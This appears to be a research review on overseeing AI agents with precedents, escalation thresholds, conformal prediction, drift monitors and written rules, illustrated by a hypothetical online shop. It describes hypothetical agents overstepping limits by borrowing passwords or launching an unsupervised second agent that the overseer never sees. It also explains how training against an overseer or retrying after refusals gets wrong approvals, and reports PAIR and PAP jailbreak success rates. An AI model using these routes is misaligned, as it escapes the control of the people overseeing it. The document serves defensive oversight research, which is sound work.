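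There is less evidence on agents. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that watched coding agents for six kinds of violation, such as stealing data or installing hidden access. On average, 59% of its detections came within three steps of the first bad action. When the researchers removed one category's examples from the prompt, the figure for that category averaged 57%.

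The small drop is encouraging but proves little. Felicia and colleagues compared the result for each missing category with the average for all six, not with that category's own earlier result, so they could have overlooked a large drop in an easy category. They also removed only the examples and apparently left the list of violation types in the prompt. Even without a precedent for hidden access, the model may still have been told to look for it.

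Deployed systems meet new categories without warning. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the security company Sangfor runs for its customers. Nobody had trained it on requests for help with gambling, and it let them through. Such requests use ordinary wording, so they don't look like attacks. Customers, such as banks, discover most gaps like this.

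On an unfamiliar threat, the classifier tended to err in one direction, either missing most of the harmful requests or blocking harmless ones. Such repeated errors are more dangerous than scattered ones because asking a similar question again gets the same wrong answer. Ming and colleagues now retrain the classifier within 16 to 24 hours of confirming a new threat. They note that a system relying on stored attacks must encounter an attack before storing it.

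All of these harms were new to a classifier, but language models learn from many texts about copyright, fraud and gambling. An agent might do something that nobody has written about, and a test that hides a familiar category can't show how an overseer would judge it. Such tests therefore probably overestimate how well an overseer would judge behaviour that is really new.

### Familiar harms in an unfamiliar form

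A classifier can also fail on a familiar kind of harm when it appears in a different format. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a small classifier built for prompts and responses. It scored an F1 of 85.2 on WildGuardTest's prompts but 9.8 on ATBench's records of agent sessions. A larger version scored 8.3 on ATBench, so size wasn't the problem. PolicyGuard, a classifier built to detect policy violations, scored 87.6 on a benchmark for that task and 7.1 on ATBench.

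Qwen3Guard's confidence also did not usefully indicate when its judgements were unreliable. On ATBench, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 49 percentage points. An overseer that escalated only low-confidence cases would have escalated the wrong ones.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports a smaller drop for Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier of harmful content. Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions for an agent to follow. It wrongly blocked about a tenth of the harmless cases in each test. Its categories describe harmful content and apply only partly to harmful actions.

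Pham and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including conversations and logs of one or more agents. After training on these, the same small model scored 66.4 on ATBench, about level with GPT-5.2. The shop's managers could do something similar by storing each precedent in several forms. This helps when the harm is familiar and only the format is new. Pham and colleagues don't claim that their classifier can handle multi-agent failures missing from its training data, and the shop's second agent might produce failures of that kind.

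### Training against the overseer

New behaviour can arise by chance, but developers can also produce it unintentionally by training an agent against its overseer. Suppose they reward the agent for completing tasks with actions that the overseer approves. Whenever the overseer wrongly approves an action that helps complete a task, training also reinforces that action, so the agent takes it more often.

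A script that hands work to a second, unsupervised agent would do well under this scheme. The overseer approves the script because it matches Precedent 1, and never blocks the second agent because it never sees what that agent does, so tasks get finished with fewer interruptions. The reward alone favours such scripts, even if the first agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Training can therefore push an agent's behaviour towards the cases that the overseer misjudges. An overseer that was right about 99% of an agent's actions before training may be right about far fewer afterwards, even though neither the store nor the overseer has changed. Its accuracy on the old actions does not predict this drop.

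Repeated attempts can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose the overseer wrongly approves 5% of the ways to carry out a forbidden action, and the agent tries a new one after each refusal. If the errors are independent, the agent has a 64% chance of getting an approval within twenty attempts. Handing decisions to the user after three blocks in a row, as Claude Code's auto mode does, would reduce that chance to 14%.

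People can add a precedent each time they discover a wrong approval. But if the developers keep training the agent against the updated overseer, the training will reward whatever bad behaviour the overseer still approves.

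## Can the overseer recognise that no precedent fits?

An overseer doesn't need to judge a new kind of action correctly if it can tell that the action is new and escalate it. But if it escalates too often, people are back to reading every request, so it needs a rule for which actions are worth a person's time.

### When is a human review worth its cost?

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for a system that can decline to answer. In the rule's simplest form, the system declines when the probability of its most likely answer is below a threshold. When some mistakes are worse than others, the system makes the choice with the lowest expected loss.

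Suppose a wrong approval costs the shop 100, a wrong block costs 5 and a human review costs 2. If *p* is the probability that an action is harmful, approving it costs 100*p* on average and blocking it costs 5(1 − *p*). Escalating costs 2 whatever the probability, provided the reviewer always decides correctly. Approving is cheaper than escalating if 100*p* < 2, so the overseer should approve when the probability of harm is below 2%. Blocking is cheaper than escalating if 5(1 − *p*) < 2, so it should block when the probability is above 60% and escalate when it is between 2% and 60%.

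| Probability of harm | Cost of approving | Cost of blocking | Cost of escalating | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4.95 | 2 | approve |
| 10% | 10 | 4.50 | 2 | escalate |
| 70% | 70 | 1.50 | 2 | block |

*Removable Defects* (2026) stresses that these thresholds depend on the stakes, so a system needs a way to change them. If wrongly approving a large bank payment would cost 10,000, the overseer should approve it only when the probability of harm is below 0.02%. The thresholds also depend on the cost of review. If each review cost more than about 4.8, the overseer should never escalate, because either approving or blocking would always cost less.

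Suppose the agent proposes the script that deactivates discount codes and also starts a second, unsupervised agent. The script resembles approved precedents, so the overseer estimates a 1% probability of harm, for an expected loss of 1, and approves it. If the true probability is 90%, the expected loss is 90. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% would catch this script, but it would also send people every routine action the overseer rates at 1%.

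Chow's rule can't prevent this, because it assumes that all classes and probabilities are known beforehand, as Dalitz notes in *kNN Confidence and Rejection*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule stops being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. These thresholds can correct errors that recur in known data, but nobody can tune a threshold for a kind of case that has not yet occurred.

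*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes declining a case because it is ambiguous from declining it because it is novel. Chow's rule is designed for ambiguous cases, but a model can be highly confident in its answer to a novel one. The confidence of language-model judges is also often a poor guide to whether they are right. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) used GPT-4's confidence without correction and aimed for 85% agreement with people. On two of the four datasets, no run reached that target. GPT-4 is an old model, but *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar problem on prose without a reference answer, where every language-model judge it tested had close to chance accuracy but was still confident.

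### Distance and disagreement

A developer can also set a maximum distance between a new action and its nearest precedent, and have the overseer escalate anything beyond it to a person. One way to set this limit is to measure the distance from each stored case to its closest neighbour, then choose the distance that 95% of cases fall within. About one familiar action in twenty would then be escalated too.

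This check would probably catch the supplier's invoice, since no stored case involves a payment. But it works only if important differences increase the distance, and a borrowed password changes only a word or two. It also escalates harmless actions that are worded unusually. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such detectors wrongly equate distance with unfamiliarity, and that uncertainty-based detectors wrongly equate uncertainty with it. They find that larger models and more data don't remove the problem.

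Disagreement among the retrieved precedents is another possible signal. If three of the five closest cases are labelled "approve" and two are labelled "block", the overseer can escalate. This works for actions that lie between approved and blocked ones, but the five cases closest to a new kind of action may all have the same label.

Five approvals are also weak evidence that an action is safe. If 2% of similar actions were harmful, there would still be a 90% chance that five chosen at random were all harmless. It would take about 150 similar precedents, all correctly approved, to be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below 2%. Most stores will have that many only for the most routine actions, so a model's estimate that the risk of harm is 1% usually rests on its general knowledge or on an assumption about what counts as similar.

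An overseer can instead use a language model to judge whether each retrieved case applies, as in Chen and Zhang's case law grounding, and escalate the new case if none does. Unlike a measure of distance between cases, this judgment can reflect why a difference matters. But the model must first detect the difference, and the same model may already have failed to do so when estimating the probability of harm.

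### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces an arbitrary threshold with one that comes with a guarantee. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses it to decide when a classifier should decline to answer. A version for the shop could work like this:

1. Set aside 199 labelled actions that are not in the store. For each one, measure the distance to the nearest precedent with the same label.
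2. Sort the distances and take the 190th smallest as the limit.
3. For a new action, measure the distance to the nearest "approve" precedent and to the nearest "block" precedent. Keep each label whose distance is within the limit.
4. If exactly one label remains, use it. If both remain, the action is ambiguous, and if neither does, it is unlike anything in the store. Escalate in either case.

The labels kept will include the correct one at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds even if distance is a bad measure of similarity, although more cases will then have to be escalated. But it requires the new action and the 199 test actions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. New behaviour breaks this condition, and so does training the agent against the overseer, because the new actions then come from a different source than the test actions.

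Even when the condition holds, the 95% is an average over all actions. If one action in a hundred starts a second agent, the overseer could be wrong about all of those actions and still meet the guarantee. Errors may also be concentrated among the actions it decides by itself, so if it decides half of all actions, up to 10% of those decisions could be wrong.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) studies LLM judges that pick the best of several answers. It finds that simple confidence thresholds become unreliable as the number of candidates grows, so it uses conformal prediction to make a shortlist, from which the judge either chooses or abstains. An overseer that only approves or blocks has less need for a shortlist, but one that selects among many categories of harm might benefit.

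### The legal test as an escalation rule

The overseer could instead use a test from legal theory's models of precedent and escalate a case whenever the precedents permit either decision. *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) applies one such model, the result model, in this way to fraudulent web shops. A national police force has used a simplified version to help its analysts.

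Their method also identifies which missing facts are worth investigating. In one example, a web shop has no trustmark and has received six complaints. The analyst doesn't know whether the shop has a page of terms and conditions, or whether a payment option it displays works. If the option doesn't work, the precedents require the analyst to classify the shop as fraudulent, with or without the terms. If it works, the case is unsettled. The analyst should therefore try to pay and need not look for the terms.

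If each dimension runs from more to less favourable, a program can check whether missing facts matter by filling the gaps first with the most favourable values and then with the least favourable. If the precedents give the same result both times, no missing fact can change it. With six unknown dimensions of six values each, this takes two checks, whereas trying every combination would take 46,656.

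The online shop could use the same method when a log is incomplete. Suppose the user requested a reversible change to live data, but the log doesn't show whether the agent tested the change or whose password it will use. Whether or not the agent tested it, Precedent 1 requires approval if the password is the agent's own, and the case is unsettled if the password is borrowed. The overseer should therefore find out whose password the agent will use and ignore whether it tested the change.

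Some evidence suggests that decisions are more accurate when precedents support only one outcome. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026), in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*, tested a looser version of the legal test, in which strength on one dimension can make up for weakness on another. Their program checks whether the precedents can justify each outcome. If they can justify both or neither, it uses the more common outcome. The table compares the program with a random forest, an ordinary classifier that combines many decision trees.

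| Dataset | Cases with only one justified outcome | Program's accuracy, all cases | Program's accuracy, those cases | Random forest, all cases | Random forest, those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University admission | 86% | 92% | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Phone company customers | 71% | 77% | 82% | 79% | 82% |
| Terrorist incidents | 76% | 95% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 14% | 67% | 75% | 66% | 71% |

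The random forest also did better on these cases, so they were probably easier in general. That is enough for an escalation rule, which only has to separate easier cases from harder ones. But on the COMPAS data, people would have to review 86% of cases. The test cases also came from the same datasets as the precedents, so these results don't show how the method handles new behaviour.

### Which checks can catch a feature that nobody encoded?

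The script with the second agent matches Precedent 1 on all five factors, so any check that uses only those factors will miss the difference. Checks that use the full text might catch it.

| Check | What it assumes | Can it catch the second agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of harm | the estimate is right for new cases | only if the model recognises the danger |
| Distance between embeddings | important differences increase the distance | only if the launch command changes the embedding enough |
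| Disagreement among precedents | the closest cases have different labels | not if they are all approvals |
| Conformal prediction | new cases are exchangeable with the test cases | only if its distance measure reflects the launch command |
| Legal test | the list of factors is complete | no |
| A model that marks applicable precedents | the model notices important differences | possibly, if it reads the whole script |

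Random checks by people don't depend on any of these assumptions. Suppose a person reviews 1% of approved actions, chosen at random, and sees the full script instead of the five factors. If the agent keeps starting second agents, the reviewer has an even chance of seeing at least one within 69 occurrences. Random review is too slow to prevent a single disastrous action, but it can reveal a recurring problem that every automated check misses.

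### Estimating when a verdict is wrong

A separate model can estimate whether the overseer's verdict is correct. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) did this for three safety classifiers, using two small probes that read the classifier's internal state. One probe estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. If a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it, though an overseer could escalate it instead.

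The researchers used two datasets of 16,422 and 11,708 prompt-response pairs. GPT-5 Nano, a language model, supplied the correct answers by applying a written policy. The probes improved every classifier's agreement with those answers on both datasets, with the largest gain from 78.7% to 92.0%. They caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed.

Probes that used only the classifier's output score caught 10 to 48 percentage points fewer, because many of the missed items had received confident "safe" verdicts. This is encouraging for the case of the 1% estimate, since the internal state can contain signs of danger that the final score does not reflect. However, the probes had learned from labelled examples of the same kinds of harm. Agreement also fell for two of the six classifier-dataset combinations when measured against human labels instead of GPT-5 Nano's,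 in one from 98.7% to 95.7%.

Sandoval and Topcu then tested new kinds of harm with one classifier, Llama Guard 3. They left ten categories of harm out of the probes' training. In each run, they added one of these categories to ordinary traffic and raised its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. A monitor raised an alarm when the probes flagged unusually many verdicts as doubtful. It raised an alarm in all 100 runs with a new category, typically when that category made up 11.5% of the traffic, and a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs without one.

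About 420 items from the new category would already have arrived by the time of a typical alarm. Because the monitor detects a trend, it can't stop the first harmful action. A standard monitor that tracked only the classifier's output scores also detected all 100 campaigns, slightly later and with no false alarms in the 90 clean runs. The internal state therefore seems more useful for correcting individual verdicts than for detecting a shift.

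In another experiment, the researchers introduced several categories in succession and updated the monitor's baseline for normal traffic after each repair. In two of the five sequences, the last category never triggered an alarm. The researchers also point out that a shift in traffic can make the probes' estimates unreliable, so a low estimated error rate is weak reassurance after a shift.

### Shifts that overall statistics miss

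A monitor can fail because it measures the wrong thing. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tracked several measures on toxic online comments. In one test, they trained a classifier on older comments and applied it to 6,500 from 2017. In another, they trained it on one dataset and applied it to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers.

| Measure of change | Alarm threshold | Comments from 2017 | DynaHate |
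|---|---|---|---|
| Overall wording | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Classifier's average uncertainty | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 (alarm) |
| Average estimated toxicity | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 (alarm) |
| Share of comments attacking someone's identity | 0.005 | 0.033 (alarm) | not available |
| Share of comments that are toxic and missed | 0.005 | 0.012 (alarm) | 0.131 (alarm) |

On the 2017 comments, the classifier missed more toxic content while its uncertainty hardly changed. Both measures that triggered alarms relied on human labels. One used annotators' labels for attacks on identity, and the other counted missed toxic comments, which requires knowing which comments are toxic. A live system would not have either set of labels immediately. The experiment is good evidence that overall statistics can hide a harmful change, but people had already thought to label the feature that revealed it.

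Whether an alarm is triggered also depends on the thresholds chosen. A limit of 0.25 for overall wording would have triggered one on DynaHate. Xin and colleagues describe their thresholds as operating choices, not universal constants.

### Recognising a risk that isn't on the list

ProGuard, the model trained to notice when a list of harms lacks the right category, comes closest to addressing the missing factor. Yu and colleagues trained it on about 87,000 examples of text and images, using a list of 11 broad categories and 28 narrower ones. They randomly removed categories from the list in the prompt. When the right one was missing, they rewarded the model for recognising this, and rewarded it further for proposing a name similar in meaning to the missing category.

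ProGuard scored higher than two older general models at detecting missing categories, but the names it proposed for them were often far from the right ones. On three text collections, its names scored between 20 and 33 out of 100, compared with 11 to 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and below 9 for GPT-4o-mini.

For an overseer, the main limitation is that the test contained only unsafe content, and the models had to decide which category it belonged to, if any. A script that deactivates discount codes looks safe, so the overseer might never check whether it fits a category. The shop's managers could instead have a language model check every script for effects that the factors don't describe, and escalate whatever it finds. They would need to test this on harmless scripts too, since almost every script has some effect that the five factors don't describe.

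### How many escalations can people handle?

Escalation relies on people, whose time is limited. Suppose the shop's agents take 5,000 actions a day and the overseer escalates 5% of them. At two minutes each, the 250 reviews would take more than eight hours. Regime-Conditional Verification needed a median of 600 new labels after each alarm. A language model supplied them in the experiment, but a person taking one minute per label would need ten hours.

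*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of cases it abstains on below a fixed limit. Managers can get a similar effect by raising the assumed cost of a review when reviewers are busy. At a cost of 4 instead of 2, the overseer would approve below 4% and block above 20%, so it would escalate far fewer cases but make more wrong approvals and wrong blocks.

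The quality of reviews can also decline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how people supervise automated systems. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view. Long use of automation can also weaken their vigilance and the skills they need to notice mistakes. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers supervising coding agents relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

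Mitchell and colleagues are arguing for a position, and much of the research they cite concerns other kinds of automation. But Anthropic's experiment with professional testers supports their position, since the testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

Better automation may make this worse. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that as a machine takes over more of the work, its operators lose the practice they need when it fails. If an automated overseer decides all the routine cases, people get only the strange ones and miss the cases that would have taught them what normal looks like.

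Poor reviews also change the result of Chow's rule. If reviewers miss a share *m* of harmful actions, escalating costs 2 + 100*mp* instead of 2. With the shop's costs, escalation is worthwhile only if reviewers catch at least 42% of the harmful actions they see. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. With reviewers like that, the overseer would do better never to escalate and to block any action with a probability of harm above about 4.8%. Reviewers who see only doubtful cases would probably be more careful than testers who had to approve every command, but the managers shouldn't assume so.

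They can measure it by occasionally adding harmless imitations of dangerous actions to the queue and counting how often reviewers block them. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and building pauses into the process. The evidence on suggestions is another reason to hide the overseer's own leaning until the reviewer has decided.

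## Would written rules handle new cases better?

The script that starts a second agent gets past most of the checks an overseer could run, because no precedent or factor concerns unsupervised agents. The shop's managers could have ruled it out with one sentence, "People must be able to see and stop whatever our agents do," even if they had never imagined such a script.

### What a general rule can cover

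A precedent records a decision, but often not its purpose. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) retells the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a father who teaches his son to take off his hat in church by doing it himself. The boy can't tell which features of the act to copy, such as which hand his father used. Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, held that such practices get their meaning from a value they serve, such as courtesy. The same value can call for different or even opposite behaviour in a new setting, so someone who knows only the old examples may get the new setting wrong.

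Each of the four new actions that caused trouble for the shop's precedents could have come under a rule.

| New action | Specific rule | General rule |
|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice | Ask before making a payment | Ask before doing anything nobody can undo |
| Deactivating codes with a borrowed password | Use only credentials issued for the task | Stay within the permissions people gave you |
| Deactivating codes and starting a second agent | Do not start other agents | People must be able to see and stop whatever agents do |
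| Deactivating codes untested, after the ban | Test every command before using it on live data | Take no avoidable risks with live data |

Specific written rules work on a new kind of action only if somebody foresaw it, but general rules don't depend on that. Rewriting one sentence in a rule is also easier than finding every old approval that conflicts with a ban.

People can debate a rule before any agent acts on it, and they don't have to agree on much to accept it. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, points out that drivers can accept a 60 mph speed limit, and agree that it applies to a particular defendant, without having a theory of criminal punishment.

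General rules have drawbacks, though. Sending an email is irreversible, so an agent that must ask before doing anything irreversible would need permission to email a customer back. The managers would soon add exceptions, but these would cover only the cases they had thought of. It is also unclear whether people can "see" a nightly job that appears in a log nobody reads.

### What precedents settle

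Sunstein describes two common attacks on rules. One is that people bring contested moral and political views to any rule they interpret. The other is that rules are too crude for the variety of human affairs, so nobody should decide a case without looking closely at its details.

Precedents help with both problems. If reviewers have let an agent send order confirmations on its own but blocked a mailing to four thousand customers, those decisions make it much clearer which irreversible actions the managers worry about. The managers could reach those decisions without agreeing on what makes an action worrying.

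Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. People agree on the result and a modest explanation for it, but not on the fundamental principle. For example, some want to protect an endangered species for its own sake, and others because it may one day provide a medicine. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he adds that when people in a legal dispute disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more specific. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, similarly explained why the US Sentencing Commission had relied on past practice. Its members could not rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserved, because there were good arguments on opposing sides.

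However, such agreements can fail to settle new cases. Suppose one manager wants to block borrowed passwords because the agent lacks permission, and another because the logs would show the wrong user. They agree about Precedent 2, but then an agent borrows a password with its owner's written consent, which satisfies the first manager but not the second. Their earlier agreement can't settle this case because they never had to choose between their reasons.

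General rules can hide disagreement in the same way. Sunstein notes that people who agree that murder is wrong still disagree about abortion. A very general principle may also constrain a decision too little. Caputo recounts Sunstein's criticism of *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise a woman against her will. Justice Holmes reasoned from the public welfare, a principle broad enough to support almost anything, and did not test it against narrower principles that could also explain the earlier cases. An overseer told only to "protect the business" could make the same mistake.

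### Is reasoning from precedent really a separate method?

In *Analogical Reasoning* (2021), Sunstein breaks an argument by analogy into five steps. The first three establish that an old case has certain features, that a new case shares some of them, and that the law treats the old case in a certain way. The fourth, which Sunstein considers crucial and the most difficult, is to find a principle that explains that treatment. The fifth is to apply the principle to the new case.

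The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin think little remains of analogy on close inspection. In *The Mystification of Common-Law Reasoning* (2008), they argue that judges can plausibly decide in only two ways, by deducing the answer from an authoritative rule or by using ordinary moral and empirical reasoning. Philosophers call the moral part reflective equilibrium. As Alexander describes it in *Banality of Legal Reasoning*, people start from judgments about particular situations, infer tentative principles that would support them, and work out what those principles imply for other situations.

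Suppose an overseer blocks the new product descriptions because they resemble Precedent 2. If it relies on the principle "never borrow credentials", it is following a rule. If it weighs the use of the password against the benefits of the change, it is making a fresh moral judgment, and the precedent is at most one consideration. Alexander and Sherwin add that even if analogies could guide judges, they would tend to lead them into error without settling anything.

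Horty's reason model is a third possibility. Horty agrees that lawyers have no special way of reasoning, since judges in this model use ordinary reasoning. But judges can't weigh everything afresh, because their decisions must respect the ranking of reasons set by past cases.

Alexander and Sherwin could answer that a ranking of reasons is really a set of rules, and Horty's proof that the reason model is equivalent to a model of narrowing rules partly supports them. But in the rule model they defend, a judge must either apply an earlier rule or overrule it, and cannot distinguish the new case. Horty's reply therefore seems to succeed against the claim that only two options exist. It helps less with new cases, because both sides agree that a judge must use ordinary judgment where the ranking doesn't settle the case. In an automated overseer, that means the language model's judgment, unless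 the overseer escalates the case.

A review of Alexander and Sherwin's book *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* raises a different doubt, that judges may not deduce their answers from rules. Some psychologists think that people usually reach moral judgments by intuition and find the arguments afterwards. If legal reasoning is just ordinary reasoning, judges probably do this too. Language models' explanations can be just as misleading, as GPT-4o's citations of precedent showed.

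### Principles with cases attached

Caputo applies this debate to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. He compares Dworkin's theory with Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that trains a model to give the answers that best match a list of written principles. Dworkin's ideal judge first discards interpretations that don't fit the important past decisions, then chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo matches the first stage to a model's initial training on large amounts of text, and the second to its later training on principles. He acknowledges that the match is loose, because the judge also rejects an interpretation that states no principle of justice, while a model in initial training learns whatever patterns the text contains.

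The weakness of principles is that they are vague. Anthropic's researchers tried training a model on little more than the idea of doing what is good for humanity, and warned that this leaves the AI system to interpret what that means. Dworkin's theory has a similar problem, since nobody can be sure what a particular judge will think justice requires.

Caputo pairs Sunstein's theory with case-based alignment. In one version, experts choose a feature that might matter, such as the age of an internet user. A language model then rewrites a starting case with different ages, and people decide each version. If they treat a 15-year-old and a 19-year-old differently, the system can learn that age matters without anyone explaining why. Caputo objects that the experts have already decided which differences to examine.

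He proposes combining the methods. People would choose or write principles, a model would generate cases that test them, and the same people would decide those cases. If supporters of different principles choose the same outcome, they have reached an incompletely theorized agreement. Higher-order principles would settle conflicts, for instance by protecting minorities from the majority's preferences.

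Suppose the shop's managers tried this with their rule about seeing and stopping agents. The model might generate cases such as a nightly job that any employee can cancel, a helper program that runs for ten seconds, and a script that launches another agent. The managers could then decide the last case before a real agent tried it. This seems to be the most promising part of the proposal for handling new behaviour, since the principle directs the search towards cases nobody has met. But the search is limited to cases the model can produce. Caputo also says only experiments can show which of these combinations work.

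### Detailed rules or short principles with cases?

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested part of this question in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They start from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. They worry, for example, that a model with a rule against helping with cyberattacks would refuse to help an instructor whose students will attack a simple website set up for the course.

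They wrote a detailed code covering twelve categories of harm, with objectives, rules, defaults and instructions on style. The alternative was a short set of principles, such as "reflect well on social norms and applicable law", with illustrative cases. They first put each version into the prompts of three models and told them to reason about safety before answering. They then tested the models on 313 harmful requests, both as written and disguised by two attacks, PAIR and PAP. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request to get past the model's refusals. PAP uses persuasion, here misleading claims about who is asking or why.

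In a second experiment, the researchers trained two of the models on 500 harmful requests with suitable answers. One version learned to refuse with a stock sentence. Another learned from reasoning that cited the detailed code, and a third from reasoning produced with the short principles and cases. After training, the models received requests without any rules or cases.

The researchers' final method, CADA, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to give the ones that earn a high reward. Complying with a harmful request earned −1, refusing without reasons earned 0 and refusing with reasons earned 1. All the training requests were harmful, so a model could have earned the highest reward by refusing everything with reasons. To discourage this, the researchers added a penalty for behaving too differently from the original model.

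The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with under attack.

| Version | Llama-3-8B, PAIR | Llama-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44 | 19 | 84 | 49 |
| Detailed code in the prompt | 78 | 62 | 56 | 27 |
| Principles and cases in the prompt | 72 | 56 | 48 | 20 |
| Trained to refuse | 37 | 9 | 51 | 6 |
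| Trained on reasoning from the code | 38 | 15 | 80 | 40 |
| Trained on reasoning from principles and cases | 30 | 12 | 79 | 31 |
| CADA | 20 | 8 | 76 | 23 |

Principles with cases did better than the detailed code in every column, both in the prompt and in training. But for Llama, putting either version in the prompt made the attacks succeed much more often than giving no instructions. PAIR also succeeded more often against a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the code (59%) or the cases (55%) than with neither (34%). So Jin and colleagues show that cases did less harm than detailed rules in these prompts, but not that cases reliably helped.

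Without an attack, the original Llama complied with under 1% of the requests and Deepthought with 6%. CADA reduced both figures to 0.2%. It also lowered the success rate on two other collections of harmful requests, with and without attacks. However, the PAIR attack still succeeded against Deepthought more than three-quarters of the time.

The researchers measured over-refusal with 250 harmless requests, some containing alarming words, such as a question about how to "eliminate" jobs at a company. The detailed code in the prompt made all three models less helpful on these requests. Training on stock refusals did too, which makes its good results under attack less attractive. CADA raised the share that Llama answered from 88.0% to 89.1% (about three more requests) and the share that Deepthought answered from 88.8% to 91.2% (about six more). Scores on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge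 changed by 0.3 points at most.

This benefit could come from a shorter and less confusing prompt rather than from the cases, because the experiment has no version with the short principles alone. The shortened examples in the paper's appendix suggest this, since the sample prompt for the case-based version includes an instruction to think about safety but no case, and none of the sample reasoning mentions one. CADA also has no counterpart trained by reinforcement learning on the detailed code, so its lead over the other versions can't show that cases are better than rules.

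Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list of harms makes a model neglect harms that aren't on it, which would matter a great deal for new behaviour. But they don't report separate results for listed and unlisted harms. Their main example is a request for the techniques of professional hitmen. Llama had the detailed code in its prompt, but it classed the request as breaking no rule and answered it. Violent crime was the first category on the list, so the model misapplied a rule that covered the case.

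The experiment also differs from oversight by precedent because its models themselves decided how to answer requests, and the trained versions had no stored cases to consult. Managers of such a model could not expect to change its next decision by correcting one label. Both base models date from 2024 and have only eight billion parameters, so their trouble with a long code is weak evidence about current overseers.

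### Classifiers that read a policy

Some newer classifiers are built to apply whatever rule a developer gives them. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, present one with three billion parameters. It receives a piece of content and a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The model assigns a score to each possible answer, *z*(yes) and *z*(no), and a program turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

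*s* = e^*z*(yes) / (e^*z*(yes) + e^*z*(no))

Content that scores above 0.5 counts as a violation. A developer can change the policy by asking a different question, without retraining the model or collecting precedents.

The training relied heavily on examples, about 54 million of them. To make some of them, a language model rewrote a harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a closely related one. One such text encourages somebody to set fire to a house while people are asleep inside. The classifier was asked about each rule separately and had to answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. This taught it to answer the specific question instead of flagging any alarming text.

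The researchers then tested Shieldstral on 52 categories they had designed separately, with different names and boundaries from those used in training. It reached an F1 of 91.3, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which is nearly seven times as large, reached 94.1. On ordinary safety benchmarks, both models averaged 84.9.

On a separate validation set, a version trained only on public data caught 46% of violations, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Adding the generated examples raised the share of violations caught to 95% but lowered the share of correct alarms to 76%. F1 rose from 61.1 to 84.4. The same language models had written both the generated examples and the validation set, so some of that gain may reflect familiarity with their style. Even so, the result suggests that a model may need many contrasting cases before it can apply an unfamiliar rule well, so written rules may not remove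 the need for cases.

These classifiers are useful when the managers can name their concern. They could write the question "Does this script start anything that people cannot see or stop?" and apply it to every action the same day. But ten of the twelve broadest categories in Shieldstral's test had a rough counterpart in Shieldstral's training data, so the test mostly measured how well it handled new wordings and boundaries for known harms. The test also used written content, not agents' actions, and PolicyGuard's failure on agent records suggests that success with one doesn't guarantee success with the other.

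### What would a fair comparison look like?

None of these experiments compares rules, precedents and a combination of both on behaviour that neither the rules nor the precedents mention. Case law grounding beat written guidelines, but the test comments were much like the stored ones. Class-RAG did worse with distant examples than with none, but its developers didn't test a written policy in place of the examples.

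The shop could run the missing comparison on its own overseer. The managers would choose a kind of action, such as starting another agent, and remove every specific rule and precedent that mentions it. They would then collect harmful and harmless actions of that kind and have the same model judge them with:

- no guidance beyond the instruction to approve, block or escalate
- short general principles
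- detailed rules
- precedents
- general principles and precedents together

Comparing the second version with the last would show what the precedents add, which Jin and colleagues' experiment can't show. People who wrote neither the rules nor the principles should decide the correct answers, since the writers might read their own intentions into the wording. The managers should also count escalations separately, because otherwise an overseer that sends every case to a human would look perfect.

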